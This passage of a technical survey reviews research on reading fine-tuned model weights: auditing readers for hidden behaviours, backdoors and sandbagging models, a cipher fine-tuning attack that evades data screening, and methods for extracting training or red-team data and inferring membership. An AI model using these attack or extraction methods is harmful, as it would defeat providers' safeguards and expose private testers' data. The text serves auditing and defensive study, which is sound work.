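In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their readers on more varied models. They trained the main reader on about 600 tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B from six categories. Some of these models had backdoors, some had a quirk that rarely appeared, and others followed a crude rule such as always choosing the cheapest home. The team then sampled descriptions from the reader, had a language model score their accuracy, and used DPO to make the reader favor accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

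They tested it on the benchmark from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 56 tuned versions of the same Llama model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, with the loss computed only on the assistant's messages, and half from documents that described it. All had further training not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, usually with one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right.

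With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines the model's internal activations. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that needs no trained reader. In that tool, another language model writes the openings of many texts, and the tuned model continues them without a chat template. The tool worked best on models trained on documents, where more than 80% of runs succeeded. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, which are closer to red-team data.

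AuditBench also trained every model on red-team transcripts. To teach the models not to disclose their behaviours, the team ran automated attacks, collected the successful ones, and trained on them with rewritten replies. A real safety update could be made in much the same way. But the benchmark grades only guesses about the 14 behaviours, so the 59% result is not evidence that a reader could describe those attacks.

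Shenoy and colleagues also tried their reader on an auditing-game model with 52 learned behaviours, similar to the one in the Diff Mining test. Over 100 questions, the reader identified 16 of the behaviours, compared with two when they questioned the model without it. This coverage is similar to Diff Mining's, but the reader stated the behaviours in sentences. It never described the aim behind all 52, which was to get high scores from reward models.

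On new behaviours from familiar categories, accuracy rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without a reader, it stayed below 10% at every size. The 14-billion-parameter model did far worse on AuditBench, whose behaviours and training methods were unfamiliar. Only 10.0% of its descriptions were right after training on five categories, and adding two more didn't help. An outsider reading an undocumented safety update would probably also face unfamiliar behaviours and training methods.

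If the developer never released the base model, an outsider could build the practice cases on the released model and then question that model directly. Shenoy and colleagues simulated this with two AuditBench behaviours. The reader described the behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour came from a delta added after the reader's training. Direct questioning without a reader had never revealed either behaviour.

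### The cipher that the reader never named

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model usually check the training data. Shenoy and colleagues studied an attack that gets around this check. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher using 20,000 harmless examples, then trains it on 317 harmful requests and answers, all encrypted. The model then complies with harmful requests in cipher but behaves normally in plain text.

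The team made nine such models. The reader had never been trained on encrypted text or on models that had stopped refusing harmful requests. A second language model condensed the reader's answers into five guesses per run. In 57.8% of runs, one of the guesses was that the model no longer refused harmful requests. That guess appeared at least once for seven of the nine models, but the reader never mentioned the cipher.

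The team's explanation is that the cipher's name appeared only in user messages, so the model never learned it as part of the assistant's behaviour. Red-team prompts usually appear in user messages too, with the loss masked. By analogy, a reader applied to a safety update might reveal that the model now refuses a certain kind of request, but not the wording of the testers' attacks.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues supports this more directly. They trained a reader specifically to report the three-digit code that switched on each hidden topic. This code also appeared only in the user's message. The reader got none of 100 codes right on any of five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, so the reader apparently learned nothing about the codes.

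Neither result shows that prompts are safe. In the cipher attack, the model's answers were encrypted too, so the model had learned to write in cipher. The reader's description omitted this as well, so the position of the cipher's name can't be the whole explanation. The reader may have missed the cipher because its own training included nothing like it.

The three-digit codes must also have left some trace in the weights, because the tuned models responded to the right code and not to wrong ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that recovering a trigger from such a trace may be like recovering the input to a hash function, which is hard even though checking a guess is easy. Other methods may still succeed, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for trigger words did.

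A three-digit code is also less revealing than a real prompt, because it is unrelated to the answer that follows. A refusal often repeats part of the request. If the library assistant learned to reply "I'd hate to spoil who stole the watch," the answer alone would reveal much of the question. Readers can also be trained to describe the kind of request that triggers a behavior. Some of Shenoy and colleagues' target descriptions include it, as in "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

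The evidence suggests that a reader is more likely to reveal the topics of a red-team set than the wording of its prompts. The delta may still contain the prompts even if a reader can't produce them.

### Reading a single fact

A red-team set consists of many separate prompts, so recovering a particular item matters more than naming a general habit. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tested both in *Imprint Reader*. Their reader is a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, retrained to describe whatever delta they add to it. They trained it on 17,184 deltas, each made from eight questions and answers. Half of the deltas taught a single fact and half a single behaviour.

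The team tested 100 unseen deltas of each kind, sampling 100 descriptions per delta. At least one description was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. An outsider would do worse in practice, because they would have no way to know which of the 100 conflicting descriptions to believe.

The missing facts were in the deltas. The team had kept only facts that the base model couldn't state before the training and could state after it, so the failures came from the reader. The test was also stricter than the one Goel and colleagues used, which gave partial credit for a related topic. Here a description had to state the whole fact, including its subject and any necessary qualification. Chen, Lin and Shao say their results do not demonstrate an ability to extract training data.

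A reader may be more useful to an outsider who already has a guess to check, such as which weakness a safety update addressed. The Imprint Reader gave each token of the correct description about 13% more probability, on average, with the right delta loaded than with the delta of another item of the same type. Shenoy and colleagues trained one of their readers partly on yes-or-no questions, and it answered correctly more than 90% of the time when asked whether a proposed description fitted a model.

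### Classifying adapters from their files

Some classifiers take an adapter's weights as input without running a language model. They are also trained on many adapters with known labels, but they output a label or a number instead of a sentence.

One difficulty is that files with different A and B can contain the same update. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, solve this by writing B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. The update is then

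BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only r by r, so its singular value decomposition is quick to compute, and that decomposition gives the decomposition of the whole update. Every equivalent pair of factors leads to the same result, apart from minor ambiguities such as signs. A small transformer takes these components as input.

The classifier recognised facial attributes from image adapters with an AUROC of 89.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but scored only 61.3 for emotions in the training text of language adapters. The classifier was much better at predicting language adapters' scores on a set of school science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. An adapter's file may therefore be a better guide to its performance than to the content of its training text.

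Even in image adapters, some attributes are easier to read than others. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used adapters that each reproduce one synthetic face. They found that simple directions in the weights corresponded clearly to sex and glasses, but hardly at all to an oval face. Their collection often included several adapters for the same face, split between training and testing, which probably made the task easier.

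The weights can also reveal the size of the dataset. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on different numbers of images. Smaller sets produced larger deltas, probably because the model overfitted them faster. To estimate the size of a set, the team compared the singular values in each layer with those of adapters trained on known numbers of images, then took a vote across layers. For sets of one to six images, the estimate was off by 0.36 images on average. When the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, it was right 91.9% of the time.

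If this worked for a safety adapter, it would reveal roughly how many examples the developer used. But Salama and colleagues tested only image adapters trained with a standard procedure, and an outsider often doesn't know a safety adapter's learning rate or number of training steps. Shiromani's measurements of supervised and preference stages showed that the training method also greatly affects the delta's size.

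### Invented descriptions

If every example in its training set contained a weight change, a model trained to describe such changes will tend to describe one even when there is none. When Shenoy and colleagues applied theirs to the unmodified base model, many of the behaviours it reported came from its own training set.

A reader can also detect a real change but get the details wrong. The same team tested two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability. The reader described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. But it typically described a model that answers a certain kind of question incorrectly unless the user gives a password. The passwords came from the reader's training examples, not from the models. An outsider could easily mistake such a detail for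 a leaked secret.

As a control, the team loaded either no delta or random noise in a quarter of the Imprint Reader's training cases, and trained the reader to report no new knowledge or behaviour. They also compared the right delta with a real one from another item. Relative to no delta, the wrong delta raised the likelihood of the correct description by 44% as much as the right one did. Comparing the right delta only with no delta would therefore have made the reader look nearly twice as specific as it was.

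Word lists need similar checks. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined three adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere in the weights of every adapter, so a top rank could not show what distinguished one adapter from another. The study's activation readout subtracts the average of the three adapters to remove what they share.

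The most realistic test used 213 adapters that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) examined whether a reader could report side effects that nobody had deliberately trained. They gave each tuned model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and measured whether the tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither. They then trained readers to report the change, using nine of the categories and most of the adapters.

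The team compared the readers with a constant guess (the most common answer in the training set) and with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the tuned model's internal activations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for adapters the readers had not seen in training.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
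|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Tuned model without a reader | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard reader | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Delta-aware reader | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

The standard reader beat the constant guess in only one of the four columns, though it looks impressive compared with the tuned model alone. The delta-aware reader, which receives the base model's output and the adapter's contribution as separate inputs, did better, though its lead on new categories for Gemma was under one point. Accuracy favours a constant guess when one answer is common. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, both readers beat the constant guess throughout.

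Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these scores alone don't establish a clear practical advantage for readers, since the probe often did as well. The readers did, however, write much better reports of how behaviour had changed than the tuned models wrote on their own. An outsider with both sets of weights can get more reliable answers about safety by giving both models the same requests, which is how the team produced its labels. A reader is better suited to quickly screening many adapters to choose a few for direct testing.

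## Recovering training examples or usable substitutes

A description of the training data may give its subject, but an outsider may want the examples themselves or other text that trains a model about as well. The two main methods are to sample text from the tuned model, some of which may be training examples, and to search public text for documents that would have moved the weights in the same direction as the private data.

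### Sampling from an empty chat template

*Magpie* (2024) describes a question formatted with a chat template as three parts in a row:

input = opening markers + user's question + closing markers

A chat model normally receives the user's question between opening and closing markers, then writes an answer. In the Magpie method, the model receives only the opening markers. A user's question always followed them in training, so the model writes a question, which it can then answer in the usual way. Magpie was meant to produce training data cheaply, and Llama 3 models tuned on its supervised and preference data could outscore a version of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

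The Magpie team suspected that some of these questions were the model's own training data, and Barbero and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2. Because the template comes in only after pretraining, text that follows its opening markers should resemble post-training data. The team sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version, starting each one with these markers. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector e of length 1 and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Each generated text g received the score of its closest match in the supervised training set D:

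s(g) = the largest value of e(g)·e(x) for any x in D

A score above 0.95 counted as a match, a threshold chosen by reading random pairs at different scores. This method found the many near-copies that string comparison misses. In samples of 1,000 texts, using the template's opening markers raised the average score to 0.892, from 0.857 with only the marker that starts any document.

Some training examples were much easier to recover than others. Recovery was more likely if the pretraining data contained similar text, or if the tuning set contained many versions of the same problem. An unpublished red-team prompt that appears only once meets neither condition, so it is probably harder to recover.

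A safety adapter could also be a harder target than OLMo 2. If a developer trains the adapter on top of a model that already uses a chat template, the template's markers are no longer specific to the private data, and an empty template also draws out text from all the earlier chat training. The outsider would have to work out which samples reflect the adapter, perhaps by favouring text to which the tuned model assigns a much higher probability than the base model does.

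### Does a near match prove memorisation?

Problems can differ even with a score of 0.95. In one generated problem, Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, she was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister. A model that had learned what school mathematics problems look like could write the generated problem without having memorised the training example. In a training set with 939,000 examples, many plausible problems will have a close match by chance.

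Other matches are harder to explain this way. In the arithmetic question whose wrong options differed from the original, 12³ × 6⁴ appears in both worked solutions as "(12)3 x 64", without the superscripts. A model working out its own solution would be unlikely to make the same formatting error, so it had almost certainly been trained on this text. That may have happened before post-training, though, because problems like this circulate publicly.

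A held-out set would help distinguish memorisation from learning the general distribution. Suppose the developer of the library assistant splits its 2,000 examples at random, trains on 1,000, and keeps the other 1,000 out of training. An outsider samples 10,000 texts from the model. If 300 of them closely match a training example and 290 closely match a held-out one, the model has mostly learned what such questions look like. If the counts are 300 and 20, it has memorised many training examples. A random split also controls for text the model saw in pretraining, because both halves should contain about the same amount of it.

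Barbero and colleagues' main experiments have no such control. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on its original supervised data, so they could have added one by repeating this with half of the data. Their results show that an empty template produces text very close to the training data and that at least some of this text is copied, but without the control they don't show how much of the similarity comes from memorisation.

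The difference matters for privacy, because a message that the model invents exposes no particular tester, however closely it resembles what testers wrote.

### Reinforcement-learning questions repeated word for word

Barbero and colleagues also sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from a Qwen2.5 base with reinforcement learning. Its training questions are public. The model repeated some of them verbatim, including one about dividing polynomials, and then wrote its reasoning and the correct answer.

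This is compatible with Pappu and colleagues' finding that a model memorised under 0.5% of its reinforcement-learning prompts. Barbero and colleagues show that verbatim copies occur but don't give a rate, and 0.5% of their 142,770 training questions would be more than 700. Pappu and colleagues also excluded anything that a control model could produce without training on it, whereas the Open-Reasoner-Zero test had no such control.

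Barbero and colleagues also compared how likely each training question was before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. For those questions, an outsider would need around 100,000 samples to expect one copy, down from 100 billion.

They suggest a way in which training on an answer A could make its question Q likelier, even if the developer masks the loss on Q. One step of training on the answer changes the weights by η∇log P(A | Q). To a first approximation, the question's log-probability then changes by

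η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, this quantity is positive and the question becomes more likely. In the library example, training the assistant to write "I'd hate to spoil who stole the watch" could strengthen some of the same weights that help predict "who stole the watch" in a question. If this effect is common, loss masking protects red-team prompts less than one would expect from the list of training targets. The team describes this explanation as speculative.

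Alternatively, the Qwen base model may have already memorised the questions. In experiments by Zhang and Mireshghallah, reinforcement learning on unrelated facts made models more likely to output memorised email addresses. They also cite a study in which training models to expand plot summaries led them to recite books by authors who weren't in the tuning data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could similarly have led the model to output public problems it had memorised in pretraining.

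Researchers could test this by comparing the change in likelihood for the training questions with the change for unused questions from the same sources. If both likelihoods rose equally, the model would have become more likely to generate such questions in general. A model could not have learned a private red-team prompt from pretraining if the prompt was never online, so the polynomial example is weak evidence that an outsider could recover one.

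### Training a new model on the extracted text

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether generated examples could substitute for the original training data. They collected about 930,000 examples, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the original supervised data. The scores are percentages.

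| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

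The extracted data did about as well as the original or better on six of the eight tests, although it had only 850 million tokens and the original had 1.3 billion. It fell short mainly on precise instructions, probably because the sample contained too few of them. An outsider could therefore miss a specialised part of the training set and still do well on everything else. Safety data could be such a part, and none of the eight tests measures refusals.

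The team got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 public mathematics questions, extracted 57,000 questions from it, and used these to train a fresh copy of the base model. The second model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

These results could occur even if the model had memorised nothing. Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation, and this works even when the questions are new. The team could have measured what the extracted questions contributed by having OLMo 2 answer an equal number of unrelated public questions and training a third model on those answers. Whether the model memorised its training data makes little practical difference to a developer worried about competitors, because a rival with the tuned weights can get a useful substitute either way.

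### Looking for a small, distinctive set

Unlike a general chat dataset, which contains many examples of each common type, a safety update may concern one unusual subject. That makes it more like a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Microsoft's account of this research describes using special tokens from the chat template to draw out fragments of these examples, including the trigger.

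*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a less successful test. Of 512 samples drawn from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one was about that subject. The samples were only 30 tokens long, and the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series, with no fixed phrase to memorise. Red-team prompts on one theme also vary in wording, so this test may be the closer comparison. At the same rate, 100,000 samples would include about 200 on the subject, but an outsider who didn't know the subject would still have to notice them.

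An analyst can sometimes read a repeated word from the delta without sampling any text. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly the change in a model's early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score highly after almost any tuning, so Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in several ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, such as "ledger" for "Quartz ledger:". Like Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for trigger words, this method finds a word that many training examples share but doesn't recover the sentences around it.

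### Choosing public documents that match the delta

Morris and colleagues, in their work on approximating training data, searched for substitutes without trying to reconstruct the examples. Their method, SELECT, looks through a public collection for a set of documents B that would together move the base model towards the tuned one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the aim is to maximise

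−Σ ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · Δ, summed over every document x in B

where ℓ is the loss, θ₀ stands for the base weights and Δ is the delta. (The paper prints this without the minus sign.)

Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works poorly because they are often nearly the same. SELECT instead builds the set greedily, adding one document at a time and taking account of those it already has. Suppose a model has only two weights and its delta points along (1, 1). Three documents would move the weights by

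a = (5, 2), b = (4, 1), c = (0, 3)

Their dot products with (1, 1) are 7, 5 and 3, so a and b score highest. Together they move the weights by (9, 3), which changes the first weight too much relative to the second. If the outsider instead starts with a and adds the document that brings the total closest to the delta's direction, they choose c. The total is then (5, 5), which has the same direction as the delta.

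To make searching a large collection practical, the team computes gradients only for the model's last layer and uses random projections to compress them to 4,096 numbers. Because gradients change during training, the team also computes them at artificial checkpoints, made by blending the base and tuned weights in different proportions. For classification tasks, the tuned model supplies the labels. Standard LoRA leaves the output matrix frozen, so an outsider attacking an adapter would probably need gradients from other layers.

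In the main tests, SELECT chose 1,000 documents from 10,000, and the team trained a new model on them. The classification results are accuracies (higher is better). The last two rows show perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better).

| Task | Random documents | Most predictable documents | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
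| DBPedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 2 ratings | 55.2% | 54.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| General text, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| General text, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

Using only Wikipedia passages, SELECT closed almost two-thirds of the accuracy gap between random documents and the true data on AG News. But random passages already gave 65.6% accuracy, far above the 25% from guessing, because the tuned model had labelled them. Much of the recovered performance therefore came from those labels rather than from matching the delta.

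On the smaller Llama model, simply choosing the most predictable documents worked almost as well as SELECT and required no gradients. The paper describes the private collection as web passages in one place and Wikipedia in another. Both are general text, so the test provides little evidence about specialised data.

SELECT improved performance without finding text measurably closer to the private data. On the 3B model, perplexity fell from 3.31 to 2.30, but the distance between the selected and true datasets fell only from 1.331 to 1.329. The two datasets' vocabularies overlapped no more than those of random documents. In a separate check, gradually replacing the selected documents with true ones lowered the distance to 0.685, so the measure can detect real recovery. On AG News, the most predictable documents were slightly closer to the true data than SELECT's choices (1.06 compared with 1.07),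 yet training on them produced a much worse classifier. SELECT therefore achieves functional recovery but provides little evidence about the content of the original examples.

The choice of public collection also matters. In a test with 100,000 candidate documents, a news classifier reached 79.2% accuracy when trained on Wikipedia passages and 36.3% when trained on film reviews. To find substitutes for a red-team set, an outsider would probably need a collection of similar attacks. Published red-team datasets could provide one, although a prompt that exploits an undisclosed weakness may have no close equivalent there. If some private examples had leaked into the collection, SELECT could help find them. The set it selected moved closer to the true data as the share of leaked examples rose.

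### Contrasting the tuned model with its base

The method in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* assumes an outsider who knows some or all of a question and wants the training answer, or who knows the answer and wants the question. The outsider needs the model's output and the probabilities of the tokens it generates, but not its weights.

Asking a model a training question directly rarely reproduces the training answer. The team tuned a Llama 2 model and gave it 10,000 training questions, but none of its answers exactly matched the training answers. An early difference can change the rest of the answer. For example, if the training answer starts with code and the model starts with "Here's", the two will probably continue differently. In a test on 100 examples, the team gave the model the correct text up to each point, and it predicted the next token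 correctly 83% of the time. A model that had never seen these answers could also predict many of their words, so this result doesn't mean that the tuned model had memorised 83% of the text.

The extraction method tries several paths:

1. Generate an answer and mark up to ten tokens to which the tuned model gave a probability below 0.8.
2. At each marked token, take the second most likely choice and let the model continue from there.
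3. Generate a similar set of answers with a base model.
4. Keep two of the tuned model's answers, the one most like the base model's answers and the one least like its own other answers.

The first choice is meant to catch examples the model learned only weakly, and the second those it learned thoroughly. The method improved similarity to the true text by an average of 9.96% over asking the same question repeatedly, and by 5.73% over an older extraction method. On mathematics problems, the BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.390 to 0.445 when the full question was available.

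The contrast with the base model may contribute little. Replacing the correct base with Gemma, an unrelated model from Google, hardly changed the BLEU score in a smaller test, from 0.465 to 0.463. So the method seems to benefit mainly from exploring alternative answers, and only slightly, if at all, from information about what tuning changed.

Recovering a question from its answer was harder. On mathematics problems, the method scored only 0.227 even with the full answer. An outsider seeking red-team prompts would face this harder task, since a model's refusals are easy to collect. Thousands of different requests could lead to "I can't help with that," so the refusal reveals little about which one was in the training set. The study also excluded LoRA and other methods that train only a few parameters, so its figures may not apply to adapters.

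### Faces from image adapters

The clearest recovery of private content from ordinary adapters involves image generators. People often fine-tune these models on a few photos of one person, using a made-up trigger word for that person. They can then share the adapter but keep the photos and the word private. Yao (2024) showed in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* that the adapter alone can be enough to reveal the person's face.

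Yao trained a network on adapters made from public photos of 5,000 people. The network converts an adapter's matrices into a vector that replaces the text prompt, and the tuned generator produces a picture from that vector. In tests on people outside the training set, a face-recognition program identified the right person in 99% of cases, the same rate as for pictures generated with the real trigger word. Two older methods, which search for inputs that would produce the same weight change, reached 1.0% and 1.3%.

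The attack reveals who the person is but doesn't reproduce the original photos, so the pose and background may differ. Because the image adapter is meant to draw the face, the network only has to find an input that makes the adapter do this. An attack on a safety adapter would lack this advantage, since that adapter is meant to produce refusals and the private prompts are usually only context.

Small errors also matter more in text than in images. A slightly distorted face can still identify someone, but changing a few words can turn one request into another. As with gradient matching, an outsider also can't improve a guessed sentence by small steps, which is the reason Morris and colleagues give for selecting existing documents. An attacker can get around this by adjusting the tokens' vectors, but the result may not correspond to any real words.

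Continuous inputs don't guarantee success either. The two older methods could adjust their guesses gradually, but they still failed on the image adapters. Training a network to read the adapter worked much better on those adapters, but the closest equivalent for text, the Imprint Reader, rarely recovered even a single fact.

### The evidence on safety data

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have reconstructed red-team prompts or refusal examples from a released safety adapter. The closest evidence comes from Barbero and colleagues' work on the full OLMo 2 model, whose public supervised data includes three safety collections. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should decline for various reasons, while WildGuard and WildJailbreak include harmful requests and jailbreaks. The paper's main results combine these collections with the rest of the supervised data, so they don't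 show how many safety examples were recovered.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) looked at safety data separately, aiming to stop models from becoming less safe when users fine-tune them for other tasks. Mixing in some of the original safety data helps, but developers rarely publish it, so the team had each model generate a replacement. They sampled 512 requests on each of 38 safety subjects, then collected the model's answers.

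For OLMo 2, the researchers could compare this text with the real safety data. They used MAUVE, which scores the overall similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. They also fine-tuned the model on five ordinary tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the training data, and measured how often it then gave harmful answers.

| Safety data added | Similarity of requests | Similarity of answers | Harmful answers after tuning |
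|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.95% |
| OLMo 2's original safety data | – | – | 0.60% |
| Generated by OLMo 2, unedited | 0.455 | 0.646 | 0.55% |
| AEGIS, a public dataset | 0.316 | 0.219 | 2.53% |
| BeaverTails, a public dataset | 0.309 | 0.265 | 14.01% |

The generated text was more like the real safety data than either public dataset was. Its answers scored higher than its requests, as one would expect if the developer trained the model only to produce the answers, but the comparison isn't clean because the answer scores also take the requests into account. Two collections can also be similar overall without sharing a single example, and Fang and colleagues did not count individual matches. They chose the 38 subjects themselves, so their method wouldn't reveal a subject that an outsider hadn't thought of.

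On OLMo 2, the generated text protected the model about as well as the original data, with a difference within the variation between runs. This is evidence of functional recovery, but only for preserving refusal behavior the model had already learned, which is easier than teaching a base model to refuse from scratch.

The result was also much weaker on Llama 3. Adding the model's unedited generated text reduced harmful answers only from 6.28% to 5.91%. The rate fell to 0.58% after the team filtered the requests and replaced unsafe answers with refusals. Most of the benefit therefore came from these edits, which an outsider can make without recovering anything the developer wrote.

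Researchers could test this directly with OLMo 2's public data by training a safety adapter on a random half of the three collections, trying to extract examples from the adapter, and counting how many closely match each half. Scoring requests and refusals separately would show whether extraction recovers the testers' prompts or mainly the developer's standard replies.

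## Testing whether a known prompt or preference pair was used

An outsider who already has a text may only want to know whether the developer trained on it. A former tester might suspect that a public model was trained on a message they wrote. An attacker might want to know which published jailbreaks a safety team has already included in training. Membership inference tries to answer such questions by giving each candidate text a score that should be higher for training examples, known as members, than for other text. The outsider then picks a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as a member.

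### How far the loss fell

The simplest score is the tuned model's loss, with a low loss pointing to membership. This works poorly alone, because any model finds a common phrase easy to predict, whether or not it was in the fine-tuning data. An outsider who also has the base model can measure how far fine-tuning lowered the loss:

s(x) = ℓ(x; base) − ℓ(x; tuned)

Suppose the developer of the library assistant didn't mask the questions during training, and an outsider tests three candidates. The losses are averages per token.

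| Question | Base model's loss | Tuned model's loss | Fall | Member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who stole the lighthouse keeper's watch?" | 4.10 | 3.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| "Who hid the gardener's letters?" | 4.20 | 3.85 | 0.35 | No |
| "How does the book end?" | 1.90 | 1.75 | 0.15 | No |

"How does the book end?" looks most like a member of the tuning data if we use only the tuned model's loss. The fall in loss during tuning points instead to the question about the watch, and a threshold of 0.45 on that fall separates it from the other two questions. The loss on the gardener question also fell noticeably, because tuning raised the probability the model assigns to questions of that kind.

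For a small delta Δ, the score is approximately −∇ℓ(x)·Δ, the quantity SELECT uses to rank documents. Training on x raises its score, but so does training on other examples with similar gradients.

In practice, those other examples can account for most of the fall. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 synthetic educational texts. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on the training texts and 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source, so more than four-fifths of the fall was unrelated to whether a text had been used in training.

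The average drop in loss is also noisy, because the largest drops are on specialised terms that are common in both members and non-members. Chen and colleagues therefore slide short windows along the text and count the windows in which the tuned model's loss is lower than the base model's. A single extreme token affects only the few windows that contain it.

Researchers usually summarise such tests by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The window method averaged 0.839 across eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best older test.

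### LoRA-Leak

Some earlier studies had suggested that LoRA trains too few weights for membership inference to work. Ran and colleagues challenged this with fifteen tests on adapters for three models. They trained rank-4 adapters on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, using 8,000 to 10,000 examples each. Training stopped after three passes, when the loss on unseen data was still fairly low. They compared 512 members with 512 non-members selected at random from the same dataset.

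The best test on Llama 2 7B was a version of Min-K%++, which uses only the tokens with the lowest probability under the model, after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each position. The table gives the AUC with and without the base model.

| Test on Llama 2 7B | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, tuned model only | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, compared with the base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
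| Min-K%++, tuned model only | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, compared with the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

Using the base model as a reference improved both tests on every dataset, by 0.009 to 0.086. It also worked better than reference models the team trained for that purpose, and outsiders can use it for free. The two smaller models leaked less, with a best AUC between 0.643 and 0.721 for Pythia-2.8B and between 0.546 and 0.603 for GPT-2 XL.

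Longer training made the tests much stronger. After ten passes over the training data, the best AUC approached 1, especially for Llama 2, but the models had overfitted and performed worse on new data. Ran and colleagues therefore consider three passes more representative of real adapters.

The choice of layers mattered too. With roughly the same number of trained weights, Llama 2 adapters on the feed-forward layers alone gave an AUC of 0.755 on the news data, compared with 0.601 for adapters on the attention layers alone. This matches Tan and colleagues' finding that feed-forward adapters can memorise more. (Ran and colleagues also tested four defences, including leaving out the most revealing layers.)

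These results probably overstate the risk to masked red-team prompts. Ran and colleagues did not mask prompts out of the loss, so their adapters learned to predict the news articles and exam questions as well as the answers. If a safety team masks its prompts, the loss on a prompt may be little help in telling whether that prompt was in the training data. An outsider could instead measure the loss on a refusal that follows the prompt. But if the model learned the same stock refusal for thousands of prompts, that refusal probably became more likely after similar unseen prompts too.

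### Finding members with few false alarms

AUC covers every threshold, including those that wrongly flag most non-members. An outsider who wants to identify particular examples needs a test that rarely flags non-members, so a more useful measure is the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% of non-members.

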